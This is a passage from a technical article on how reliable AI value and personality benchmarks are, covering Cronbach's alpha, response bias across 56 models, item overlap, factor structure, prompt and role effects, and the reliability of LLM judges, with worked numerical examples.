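Later users have turned this advice into a scale of labels. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe an alpha above 0.7 as acceptable, above 0.8 as good and above 0.9 as excellent, whatever the purpose of the test. AdAEM's 0.8991 is "good" on that scale, and Duan and colleagues also call it that, but the interval of 0.79 to 0.96 covers all three labels.

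Whether a coefficient of 0.90 is high enough depends on how the reader will use the scores. The following figures assume that scores are normally distributed and that errors are equally large for every model.

| Reliability | Chance that two random models are in the right order | Gap needed to separate two models at 95% confidence, in standard deviations of the models' scores | Share of pairs at least that far apart |
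|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 82% | 1.52 | 28% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 1.24 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.88 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 0.62 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.28 | 84% |

**Ranking a whole panel** of models requires the least reliability. At a reliability of 0.70, the test puts about four in five pairs of models in the right order. That is adequate for studying whether larger models tend to score higher on universalism, because errors in individual scores partly average out.

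**Comparing two close models** requires much higher reliability. At a reliability of 0.90, the test can clearly separate only about half of all pairs. If the models' win rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, two models must differ by nearly 18 points to be clearly separated, and neighbours in a ranking of 16 models are usually much closer than that. Someone choosing between two particular models should use the standard error of the gap between them, computed from scores paired by question, rather than the overall alpha.

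**Certifying one model** means showing that its score is on the right side of a fixed limit. No value of alpha can show this, because alpha depends on the differences between models. Suppose a company allows its assistant to appeal to power in at most 20% of its answers. The assistant does so in 18% of 1,000 answers, and the 95% interval is 15.6% to 20.4%, so the company can't yet be confident that the assistant meets the limit.

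A win rate isn't suitable for certification because it depends on the opponents. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of beating ten of its 15 opponents on tradition and a 10% chance against the other five. Its win rate is 63%. If the panel gains four strongly traditional models, and the original model has a 10% chance against each, its win rate falls to 52% although its answers haven't changed.

Nunnally was also writing about tests for people, which rarely have more than a few hundred questions. Few benchmarks with thousands of questions would fail a threshold of 0.90.

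### When the strongest models bunch together

A single reliability figure is an average over the whole scale, and a test may be much less precise at one end than in the middle. For ability tests, Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of ability:

reliability at that level = 1 − 1 / (information × variance of ability)

For a test with right and wrong answers, the information is the sum of P(1 − P) over the questions, where P is the model's chance of getting a question right. A question that a model is almost certain to get right adds almost no information. For 100 equally difficult questions and an ability variance of 1 on the log-odds scale, the formula gives the following results.

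| Chance of a right answer | Information | Reliability at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.89 |
| 98% | 1.96 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.99 | about 0 |

A panel with many middling models and a few very strong ones could have a high overall alpha on this test, even though the ranking among the strongest models would be close to random.

Models can reach the end of the scale in a value evaluation even though it has no right answers. AdAEM's labelling rule makes this more likely. If one model expresses universalism in 60% of its points and another in 80%, and the points are independent, the rule labels 94% of the first model's answers and 99% of the second's as expressing universalism, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to about five.

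The win rates show signs of the same crowding. To test validity, Duan and colleagues instructed o3-mini to reflect one value at a time and measured how its scores changed. Eight of the ten target values ended up above 98%. Universalism rose from 54% and achievement from 88%, both to almost 100%. Tradition fell from 98% to 95%, even though the model was instructed to reflect it. The scores respond to large changes in the middle of the scale, but near the top they can't be used to tell whether one model expresses a value more strongly than another.

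Overall alpha won't show this, so a tester should examine the top group separately. Alpha for the top group alone will usually be low, as it is for any narrow panel. It is more useful to compare the standard error of the gap between two top models with the smallest gap that would matter to a user. If the standard error is too large, the test needs questions on which those models still differ.

AdAEM's search can supply such questions, because researchers can rerun it with newer models whenever the old questions stop separating them. But each rerun produces a new test, with questions selected on a new panel of models. Researchers therefore have to compute alpha again, preferably on models that weren't used in the search, and can't compare the new win rates directly with the old ones.

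## When alpha is high for reasons other than a shared value

A high alpha doesn't show why the same models keep scoring high. They may express the value more strongly, but they may also tend to choose high numbers, the questions may repeat each other, or the score may combine two unrelated values. A longer test doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it raises alpha in every case.

### Response bias

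Response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the question. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in surveys.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write each answer as a sum:

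answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait (its position on whatever the test measures), b is its bias and ε is noise. The number k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement counts towards the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic respondent rates the first high and the second low, while a respondent biased towards high numbers rates both high.

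The tester flips the answers to reverse-keyed items before adding up the scores, so bias raises the score on forward-keyed items and lowers it on reverse-keyed ones. If every item is forward-keyed, the value θ and the bias b always appear together, and no statistic can separate them.

Suppose that a panel of models has no trait differences at all. The models differ only in bias, which has a variance of 1 across models, and every answer also contains noise with a variance of 1. The test has ten items. Each item's variance is 2, so the item variances add up to 20. If all ten items are forward-keyed, the total contains ten times the bias, with a variance of 100, plus noise with a variance of 10:

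alpha = 10/9 × (1 − 20/110) = 0.91

If five of the ten items are reversed, the bias cancels out of the total and leaves only the noise:

alpha = 10/9 × (1 − 20/10) = −1.11

The all-forward test has an excellent alpha even though it measures nothing but answering habits. With 100 forward items, alpha would be 0.99.

Real panels have both trait and bias. In the next table, their combined variance is always 1, and only the proportions change.

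| Share due to bias | Alpha, ten forward items | Alpha, five forward and five reversed | Actual reliability of the balanced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 13% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The all-forward alpha is the same in every row, so it reveals nothing about the mixture.

### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 tests to 56 models (46 open and 10 proprietary) and compared the answers with those of large human samples. Five of the tests are the scales of a 300-statement personality questionnaire. The other 24 measure attitudes to risk, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The models answered each question in a fresh conversation at temperature 0.

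The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed statements, which describe neuroticism, and 27 reversed ones, which describe calm. Among 20,993 people, the average answers to the two sets correlate at −0.82, so people who agree with one set tend to disagree with the other. Among the models, the correlation is +0.68, so models that gave higher numbers to the neurotic statements also tended to give higher numbers to the calm ones.

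| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reversed averages, on five personality traits | −0.69 to −0.82 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of the variance between respondents due to bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |
| Correlation, over 29 tests, between the share of reversed items and the average correlation between items | −0.41 | −0.95 |

The last row shows how alpha varied with the share of reversed items. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96, which most readers would take as evidence of a coherent trait. When about half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items was near zero and alpha turned negative, falling to −0.52 on one behavioural task.

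Several checks support the result. Five of the 56 models gave every personality statement the same number, but without them the forward-reverse correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74, which would put the share of bias at 78% to 87%. The link between keying and consistency held under ten ways of administering the tests, and for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Language models often mishandle negation, which is common in reversed statements, but excluding the reversed statements that contain it changed the personality correlations by at most 0.08.

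The share of bias is a ratio, and it is high partly because the models differ so little, with estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five personality traits. This is the narrow-panel problem again, but here bias accounts for most of the small differences that remain.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Prompts to Constructs* suggests that training on human feedback rewards agreement. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) suspect the same in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. All three models they tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, leaned towards agreement. After the answers to reversed items were flipped, the forward items averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than the reversed ones on a five-point scale, while the gap for people averages close to zero. But in the larger panel some models lean towards high numbers and others towards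 low ones, so a general push towards agreement can't be the whole explanation. Only these differences in lean affect alpha, because a lean that every model shared equally would leave it unchanged.

More capable models are modestly less biased. Among the open models, bias fell slightly with size, but the correlation was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

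### Testing for bias

A tester who uses a rating scale can run the same check:

1. Write reversed items, or find them in existing questionnaires, until about half the items for each value are reversed. A reversed item for tradition might describe someone who drops family customs as soon as they become inconvenient. Rewording is better than adding "not".
2. Leave the answers unflipped. For each model, average the answers to the forward items (F) and to the reversed items (R).
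3. Correlate F with R across the models. A negative correlation means that trait differences outweigh bias, and a positive one means the opposite. If the correlation is ρ, the share due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2.
4. Separate the two parts for each model. The trait is m + (F − R)/2, and the bias is (F + R)/2 − m.
5. Recompute alpha from pairs, each made of one forward item and one flipped reversed item.

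For example, a model might average 4.6 on forward tradition items and 4.2 on reversed ones, on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. Its trait estimate is 3.7 and its bias is 0.9. A test with only forward items would have scored it 4.6 and made it look distinctly traditional.

The check needs a fair number of items. With too few, noise in F and R pulls their correlation towards zero and the estimated share of bias towards 50%. Meyer and colleagues had at least 24 items of each kind for every personality trait.

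Step 5 pairs the items because the ordinary alpha of a balanced test underestimates its reliability. The bias cancels out of the total but still inflates the variance of each item. In the 85% row of the earlier table, alpha is 0.22 although the total has a reliability of 0.60. The bias also cancels within each pair, so alpha over the five pairs is exactly 0.60. Question folds work the same way if each fold has equal numbers of forward and reversed items.

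Value questionnaires often lack reversed items, and Schwartz's has none. But subtracting each respondent's overall average, as *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* and *Value Portrait* do, removes any bias that is equally strong on every item. Suppose 100 forward items measure ten values with ten items each, and the models again differ only in bias. Alpha for each value is 0.91 before the subtraction and about −0.1 after it.

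The tester has to subtract the average before calculating alpha. Otherwise alpha will still include the bias that was removed from the published scores. The subtraction works best within a single questionnaire, where Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable than it was across questionnaires and tasks.

**Forced-choice questions** need swapped options. If a model picks the traditional option 80% of the time when it is labelled A and 40% when it is labelled B, its preference for tradition is 60% and its label bias is 20 points. A benchmark that always labelled the traditional option A would report 80%. Asking every question both ways gives the cleanest estimate. A design that needs half as many queries labels the traditional option A in half the questions and B in the rest, with the same arrangement for every model.

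Swapping the order of the answer options is less effective on rating scales. Han and colleagues average over both orders, which cancels a preference for whichever option comes first but not a preference for the words "like me". In Meyer and colleagues' data, the link between keying and consistency was almost as strong after the order was reversed on every item. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on only half the items, but haven't tested this.

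A model answering open-ended questions can't favor one end of a rating scale, but anything that attracts more value labels to its answers has the same effect. In AdAEM, o3-mini may score high even on conflicting values because it gives more varied reasons than other models, or reasons that are easier for GPT-4o to label. Either would raise its score on every fold. Subtracting each model's average over the ten values before computing alpha would remove most of this effect.

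The tester can also ask opposed versions of a question, such as whether a country should limit campaign finance and whether it should leave campaign finance unlimited. A model with a settled view supports one proposal and rejects the other, for much the same reasons. If a model argues for whichever proposal the question contains, the values in its answers come from the wording. Meyer and colleagues point to a similar design, in which models respond freely to many paraphrases of a proposition. The analysis then estimates their sensitivity to the prompt separately from their stance.

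None of these checks detects social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A model with this tendency agrees that it helps its friends and disagrees that it ignores them, as a benevolent model would, so the tendency is counted as part of the trait being measured. Contreras cites research in which such answers shifted models' scores by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items.

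### Near-duplicate questions

Van der Wal and colleagues describe the extreme case, a test made of copies of one item, which is easy to spot. Partial repetition is more common and harder to spot, especially when a language model has written the questions.

Suppose a test has ten questions on ten topics, and each pair of questions correlates at 0.1 across models. Alpha is 0.53. The tester then has a language model write nine paraphrases of each question, and versions of the same question correlate at 0.9. Alpha for the 100 questions is 0.95, although they still cover only ten topics. If the tester averages the ten versions of each question and treats each average as one item, alpha is 0.55, so almost all of the increase came from repetition.

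The 0.95 applies to other wordings on the same ten topics, and the 0.55 applies to ten new topics of the same kind. The lower figure is the relevant one for a benchmark of general values.

AdAEM has about eight questions for every one that its search started from. Random folds separate related questions that share a starting point, which increases agreement between the folds. Duan and colleagues could measure this effect by keeping each group of related questions in one fold and recomputing alpha. If alpha stays near 0.90, repetition isn't the reason it is high.

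Alpha can also be high because the questions were in the model's training data. *From Prompts to Constructs* argues that high consistency on well-known questionnaires may reflect learned associations between items rather than an underlying trait. A model trained on many discussions of a personality test could answer its extraversion items alike because those items usually appear together. Newly written items on the same trait would be a better test.

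### Several values under one score

People often take a high alpha as proof that a test measures one thing. It isn't, and a small example shows why. Take 20 questions about tradition and 20 about universalism. Within each set, every pair of questions correlates at 0.6, but no tradition question has any correlation with any universalism question. If each question has a variance of 1, the 380 pairs within the sets bring the variance of the total to 40 + 2 × 380 × 0.6, or 496:

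alpha = 40/39 × (1 − 40/496) = 0.94

The total has no clear meaning, because one model can reach the same total with high tradition and low universalism as another does with the reverse. Random folds wouldn't reveal the problem, because each fold would contain questions about both values.

Factor analysis is the usual way to find out. It identifies a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that can reproduce the correlations between the items. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are connected. In this example, the analysis would find two factors, and each item would load on only one of them.

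Values often overlap more than this, and then the useful question is how much of the total comes from what all the items share. McDonald's hierarchical omega gives that share. If the general factor has a variance of 1, the formula is

omega = (sum of the items' loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the total

Schwartz's longer questionnaire, for instance, divides universalism into concern for the weak, protection of nature, and tolerance, with three items on each. If items on the same theme correlate at 0.6 and items on different themes at 0.3, the total for the nine items has a variance of 36, of which 24.3 comes from universalism in general, 8.1 from the three themes, and 3.6 from single items. Alpha is 0.84, but omega is only 24.3/36, or 0.68. Omega is the more relevant figure for comparing models on universalism as a whole.

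Sühr and colleagues point out that alpha is a special case of omega, in which every item loads equally on the general factor and there are no narrower themes. To check whether models' answers fit such a structure, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer a 60-item personality questionnaire under 100 personas. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the data, and 0.95 or more counts as acceptable. These are the averages over the five traits when the models answered all the items in one conversation.

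| | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three narrower factors per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit to a single factor. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha and omega are meaningless when the fit is this poor. Taken literally, that rule would also invalidate the human scores, since people's answers miss the threshold with one factor per trait too. The third column, which divides each trait into the three parts its designers intended, is better evidence. This division brings the human data close to an acceptable fit but makes the fit for GPT-4 much worse. These models' answers therefore don't share the structure of human answers, even though the alphas are similar.

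Factor analysis needs far more than 16 respondents, so it is rarely possible when each respondent is a different model. A tester with a small panel can still score each narrower theme separately, then compare the average correlation between items in the same theme with the average between items in different themes. In the example with tradition and universalism, these averages are 0.6 and 0, which is a clear reason not to combine the two themes.

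### Equal alphas from different answers

Two sets of answers can also have the same alpha but look quite different. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model to simulate about 270 Americans answering a questionnaire about retirement. One version gave the model seven demographic facts about each person. The other added an average of 465 of that person's answers to a large social survey.

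| | Demographic facts only | With survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of retirement planning** | | |
| Alpha | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Average correlation between items | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Average variance of an item | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Respondents sharing the ten commonest answer patterns | 27% | 18% |
| **Orientation towards the future** | | |
| Alpha | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Average correlation between items | 0.25 | 0.15 |
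| Average variance of an item | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Respondents sharing the ten commonest answer patterns | 32% | 9% |

On planning knowledge the two alphas are almost equal, although the demographic version produced a narrower and more repetitive set of people. The alphas match because the average correlations match, and alpha is not affected by the difference in spread. If every answer were twice as far from its average, all the variances in the formula would quadruple and alpha would stay the same. Garzón and colleagues' explanation of such matches, that a high alpha can come from either high correlations or large item variances, is therefore imprecise.

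The scale for orientation towards the future is more troubling, because choosing the simulation by its alpha would have meant choosing the one that missed the original study's main finding. The demographic version's alpha was closer to the 0.75 of people who took the original questionnaire, but almost a third of its simulated respondents shared just ten answer patterns. The main finding was an interaction between planning knowledge, future orientation and tolerance of financial risk. The version with survey answers reproduced it at about half the original strength, though it got the direction of another interaction wrong.

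A value benchmark can guard against this with almost no extra work by reporting the standard deviation of the models' scores and the number of distinct answer patterns alongside alpha.

### Evidence that the consistency can be real

These objections don't explain every high alpha. Serapio-García and colleagues found reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s under personas, using the same 300-statement questionnaire on which the 56 models showed so much bias. Meyer and colleagues list this study among those whose coefficients need re-evaluating. But the questionnaire is nearly balanced, and response bias lowers alpha on a balanced test, so it can't explain values above 0.90. More likely, alpha is higher under personas because they create wide variation in the trait, while models in their default state hardly differ on it.

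Serapio-García and colleagues also looked for evidence of validity by giving the same personas a second personality questionnaire and correlating the matching traits. The average correlation was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and close to zero for the Llama 2 models without instruction training. More conscientious personas of Flan-PaLM 540B also scored higher on the values that go with conscientiousness in people, with correlations of 0.74 for achievement, 0.73 for conformity and 0.59 for security.

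They also checked whether each trait correlated more strongly with its counterpart on the second questionnaire than with the other traits, and required an average gap of at least 0.40. GPT-4o passed with 0.48. GPT-3.5's reliability was also rated excellent, but its gap was only 0.28, so its five traits were not clearly distinct. Alpha cannot show this because it is calculated for one trait at a time.

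The best evidence of structure in values comes from *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*. Rozen and colleagues gave six models Schwartz's questionnaire 300 times under each of several prompts. With the plain instructions, the models either answered almost identically every time or gave conflicting answers to questions about the same value. Another prompt told the model to answer as a person who emphasises one value, such as protecting the environment or obeying all rules and laws.

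Rozen and colleagues mapped the 19 values for each model, placing values that rise and fall together close to each other, and measured how far each map was from the same kind of map for 53,472 people. For Gemini Pro at temperature 0, the distance fell from 0.87 with the plain prompt to 0.11 with the value prompt. For GPT-4, it fell from 0.92 to 0.23. When the prompt emphasised one value, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle also scored high and the values opposite it scored low. A uniform response bias can't produce this pattern, because it would raise all the values together.

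Both studies show that a model can maintain a persona consistently across many questions. They are weaker evidence about benchmarks that test models without a persona, because the prompts supply most of the variation. Rozen and colleagues' prompts also came from the same theory as the questionnaire, so some of the agreement with Schwartz's circle may reflect what the models had learned about related words and ideas.

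The response-bias figure of 81–90% may be too high for a typical value benchmark. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk questionnaires but no value questionnaires, and used models only in their default state. Most of the models were open, with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The ten proprietary models, which are closer to what many value benchmarks test, had weaker but still positive forward-reverse correlations, though ten are too few for a firm estimate. Subtracting each model's average, as value researchers usually do, would also remove part of the bias. A tester can check the figure for a particular panel by adding a few dozen reversed or swapped questions for each value.

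## What random question folds leave untested

Reversed questions deal with one kind of habit that repeats in every fold, but many other conditions also stay the same across folds. In a typical benchmark, every question has the same instructions, answer format and language, one program scores all the answers, and the whole test runs within a few days. If these conditions favor some models, as an agent scaffold can, alpha counts the advantage as a real difference between models.

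Suppose the prompt tells models to answer in one sentence. A model that usually lists several considerations now has to leave most of them out, and it may drop appeals to tradition first. It will then score low on tradition in all five folds. The same model might have scored near the top with a prompt that allowed a paragraph, but shuffling the questions can't reveal that.

### Splitting the variance by facet

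Generalizability theory extends classical test theory to this problem by replacing the single error term with a separate one for each facet, meaning each condition of testing that could have been different, such as the question, the prompt or the scorer. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the aim as finding how far a score generalises to other conditions that the researcher would have accepted equally. The tester must first decide which conditions those are. If a company will only ever use one prompt, other wordings don't matter to it, but a benchmark's ranking of models "on tradition" is meant to hold for any reasonable wording.

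With prompts and questions as the facets, each score is a sum of effects:

score = overall average + model + prompt + question + (model × prompt) + (model × question) + remainder

The prompt effect raises or lowers every model equally, so it doesn't alter a ranking. The model × prompt effect does, because it is the extra amount that a particular prompt adds to a particular model's score. If the remainder is small, the reliability of a ranking is

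reliability = Var(model) / (Var(model) + Var(model × prompt) / number of prompts + Var(model × question) / number of questions)

For example, the model variance might be 4, the model-by-prompt variance 4, and the model-by-question variance 100, with 1,000 questions. Under a single prompt, the model × prompt effect is identical in every fold, so alpha treats it as part of the true score:

alpha from random folds = (4 + 4) / (4 + 4 + 0.1) = 0.99

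reliability across prompts = 4 / (4 + 4 + 0.1) = 0.49

With eight prompts, the model-by-prompt term shrinks to 0.5 and the reliability across prompts rises to 4/4.6, or 0.87. This kind of calculation, which predicts a test's reliability before anyone runs it, is called a decision study.

| Prompts | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
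| 4 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| *Alpha from random folds, one prompt* | *0.89* | *0.99* | *0.999* |

A test of 100 questions in eight wordings is more reliable here than a test of 10,000 questions in one wording, even though the 10,000-question test has a higher alpha.

The extra prompts don't have to increase the number of queries. The tester can give each of the eight prompts its own 125 questions, using the same pairing for every model, and the reliability is still 0.87. If those eight groups also serve as the folds, alpha matches this reliability. Each fold has a variance of 4 + 4 + 100/125, or 8.8, and the covariance between folds is only 4, so alpha is 0.87.

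To estimate the variances, the tester can run a pilot in which every model answers two halves of the questions under each of two prompts. The covariance across models between the two halves under the same prompt estimates the model variance plus the model-by-prompt variance, which total 8 in the example. If the halves come from different prompts, the covariance estimates only the model variance, which is 4. Two prompts give only a rough estimate, so a real pilot should use more. *psychometric core* has R code for both the pilot and the decision study, with prompts, models and runs as facets.

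*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that language models make this planning easier. Older studies with human raters were limited in how many raters and occasions they could include, but with models, sampling more of any facet only requires more queries. The paper recommends that the pilot vary whatever will vary in actual use.

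Published estimates of how much the prompt affects scores vary widely. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines tests that read a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores, and reliability with one prompt template was 0.018. The spread between four models was 0.102 in the published scores but 0.023 after averaging over 36 templates. In contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and attributed little of the variance to them, even counting their interactions with the model. A tester therefore can't assume that an estimate from another test applies to their own.

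### Roles, topics and languages

Didenko and colleagues built GYROval to find out which conditions change the ranking of models. Its 224 scenarios cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight narrower values. The model either advises a person, acts as an agent, chooses on the person's behalf, or judges someone else's behaviour. Half the scenarios set secular against sacred values, and the other half set emancipative values (personal freedom and equality) against obedience. Twenty models answered in English at temperature 0. Eleven of them also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English version at the temperature their developers recommend.

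Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately under each condition and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all the rankings are identical. If m rankings are unrelated, W is about 1/m, not 0, so a W of 0.51 is well above chance for four roles but no better than chance for two languages. Converting W to the average rank correlation between conditions, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), makes the rows easier to compare.

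| What varied | W, emancipative | W, secular | W by chance | Average correlation, emancipative | Average correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four roles | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Seven themes | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Two languages | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Two temperatures | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Agreement was above chance in every row, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the models largely keep their order. That conclusion is fair for temperature and language but overstates the agreement across roles, particularly on the secular scale, where the average correlation between the rankings from two roles is only 0.35. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but models in the middle changed rank considerably. On the secular scale, gpt-oss-120b was 4th in one role and 18th in another.

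Some of that movement comes from having few scenarios, since each role has 28 per scale and each theme has 16. Didenko and colleagues estimated how much by shuffling scenarios between roles and between themes, which in effect creates random folds of the same size. The Spearman-Brown formula converts their average correlations into an approximate alpha for each way of dividing the test.

| Folds | Emancipative | Secular |
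|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| By theme | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| By role | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Each row uses the same answers, grouped differently. A tester who used random folds would report 0.84 for the secular scale and miss that the ranking depends on the model's role.

Scores changed more than ranks did. Averaged over the models, 57% of answers were on the counted side when the model acted as an agent and 80% when it judged other people's behaviour. This 22-point gap is slightly larger than the 21-point gap between family and science scenarios. The Russian translation changed scores by only 3 to 4 points on average.

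That small language effect may not hold for other tests. In an earlier study, Didenko and colleagues asked six models short attitude questions in five languages, and changing the language often shifted the answers more than changing the model did. They attribute the smaller effect in GYROval mainly to its detailed scenarios, but the theory, the questions and the models all changed between the two studies, so the cause is uncertain.

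GYROval used one prompt template and one order of options throughout. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify which option counts toward the score in 141 scenarios, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score higher under every role, theme, language and temperature, which would make the rankings agree more. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but there is no record of how large the pilot was or which models it covered. A rerun with swapped options is planned but has not been done.

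### Wording and answer format

Researchers were already measuring the effect of wording in 2023, when MoralChoice put moral dilemmas to 28 models in six forms (three question templates, each with two orders of the options) and measured how consistent each model's answers were. Didenko and colleagues also describe two later studies of ordinary benchmarks. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues found that W across prompt templates was below 0.55 on 10 of 25 tasks, and that 15 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases that ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. PromptEval, which covered 100 templates of a general knowledge test, found that scores within a subject typically differed by about 10 points between the best and worst templates, but that rankings averaged over subjects hardly changed. The designs still work, but the models in the early studies are long out of date, so the sizes of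 these effects may be too.

Changing a question's format is a bigger change than rewording it. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) compared several formats on 5,144 situations from four existing collections, including *Value Portrait*. They tested 35 configurations of open models, 15 of which had no instruction training. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own response to each situation. It also filled in a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

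For each model, Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten values under each format and compared the rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. Between the questionnaire and free text it was 0.04, based on 14 configurations. GLM-4.7's top two values were stimulation and benevolence in ratings, self-direction and benevolence in choices, and security and achievement in free text.

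The 0.04 doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the questionnaire describes people while the free-text task presents dilemmas. The main scoring software also found no value in nearly half of the free-text answers, and no configuration met the coverage that Chetvergov and colleagues had required to claim a shared profile. But the 0.43 between ratings and free text comes from the same situations, and it is low enough that one format can't substitute for the other. Random folds would miss this difference between formats because each fold check stays within one format.

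Contreras also checked whether his 25 models behave as they describe themselves on his questionnaire, which had alphas of 0.93 to 0.97. He collected 2,500 free-text answers to 20 everyday requests that let models show the questionnaire's five traits, such as caution or wordiness, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers. The average correlation between a model's self-description and its human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

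Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this gap. Correcting for it leaves four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. The ratings were most reliable for caution, yet its correlation with self-description was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less cautious than average, but raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but its interval includes zero. Each correlation covers only 25 models and is therefore imprecise, so the average is the stronger result.

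The models' ranking also changed with the question format within the questionnaire. Contreras wrote some items as direct statements and others as short scenarios with four options, and the models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). Each topic had only five scenario items, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. Even so, someone who had seen only the alphas would have expected the rankings to match.

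### The scorer

Scoring software matters in the same way, since a quirk in how GPT-4o labels AdAEM's answers affects all five folds. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five scoring methods on the same free-text answers and compared four of them with the fifth, a classifier that labels each sentence. On individual answers, the four had rank correlations with this classifier from 0.31 to 0.98 and agreed with it about the leading value 31% to 82% of the time. The closest match was the same classifier applied to whole answers. All five methods still ranked the models almost identically on an overall consistency index, with correlations of 0.97 or more. The researchers warn against taking this agreement as reassurance, because part of the index comes from the models' choices, which are the same whichever scorer is used.

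*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) checks judge models by having them mark the same answers several times, as Lee and colleagues do, but uses McDonald's omega instead of alpha. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) objects that repeated marking holds the instructions fixed and measures only the randomness of the judge's output.

Suppose a judge at temperature 0 marks 200 answers five times and gives identical marks each time, so its reliability over runs is 1.00. The tester then replaces "rate how strongly the answer supports tradition" with "rate how traditional the answer is", and the judge starts to give high marks to answers that merely describe a custom. Reliability over runs is still 1.00, but the marks have changed, and the ranking of models may have changed too. *Three Ways* therefore recommends varying the phrasing of the instructions and estimating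 the resulting variance. In 200 simulated studies, each with 210 responses and three phrasings, this design estimated the effect of phrasing correctly on average, but individual estimates were imprecise because there were only three phrasings.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, keep the two questions apart. They give a judge the original prompt and three slightly altered copies, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. One statistic estimates how much of the variance in the judge's scores reflects real differences in quality, and should exceed 0.7. The other is a CV across the four prompts, which should stay below 0.1. If a judge passes the first test and fails the second, the likely problem is sensitivity to the prompt. (This CV measures how much the precision of the judge's ratings varies between prompts,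 so it has little in common with AdAEM's.)

Averaging several judges reduces the effect of quirks that differ between them. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), one judge model had a reliability of 0.71 and the average of four had 0.91, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For the trait that was hardest to observe, the figures were 0.49 and 0.79.

But judges may also share a bias that averaging can't remove. On Contreras's responsiveness scale, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models and at 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. It is still a good reason to include some human labels when checking a scorer, because a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first.

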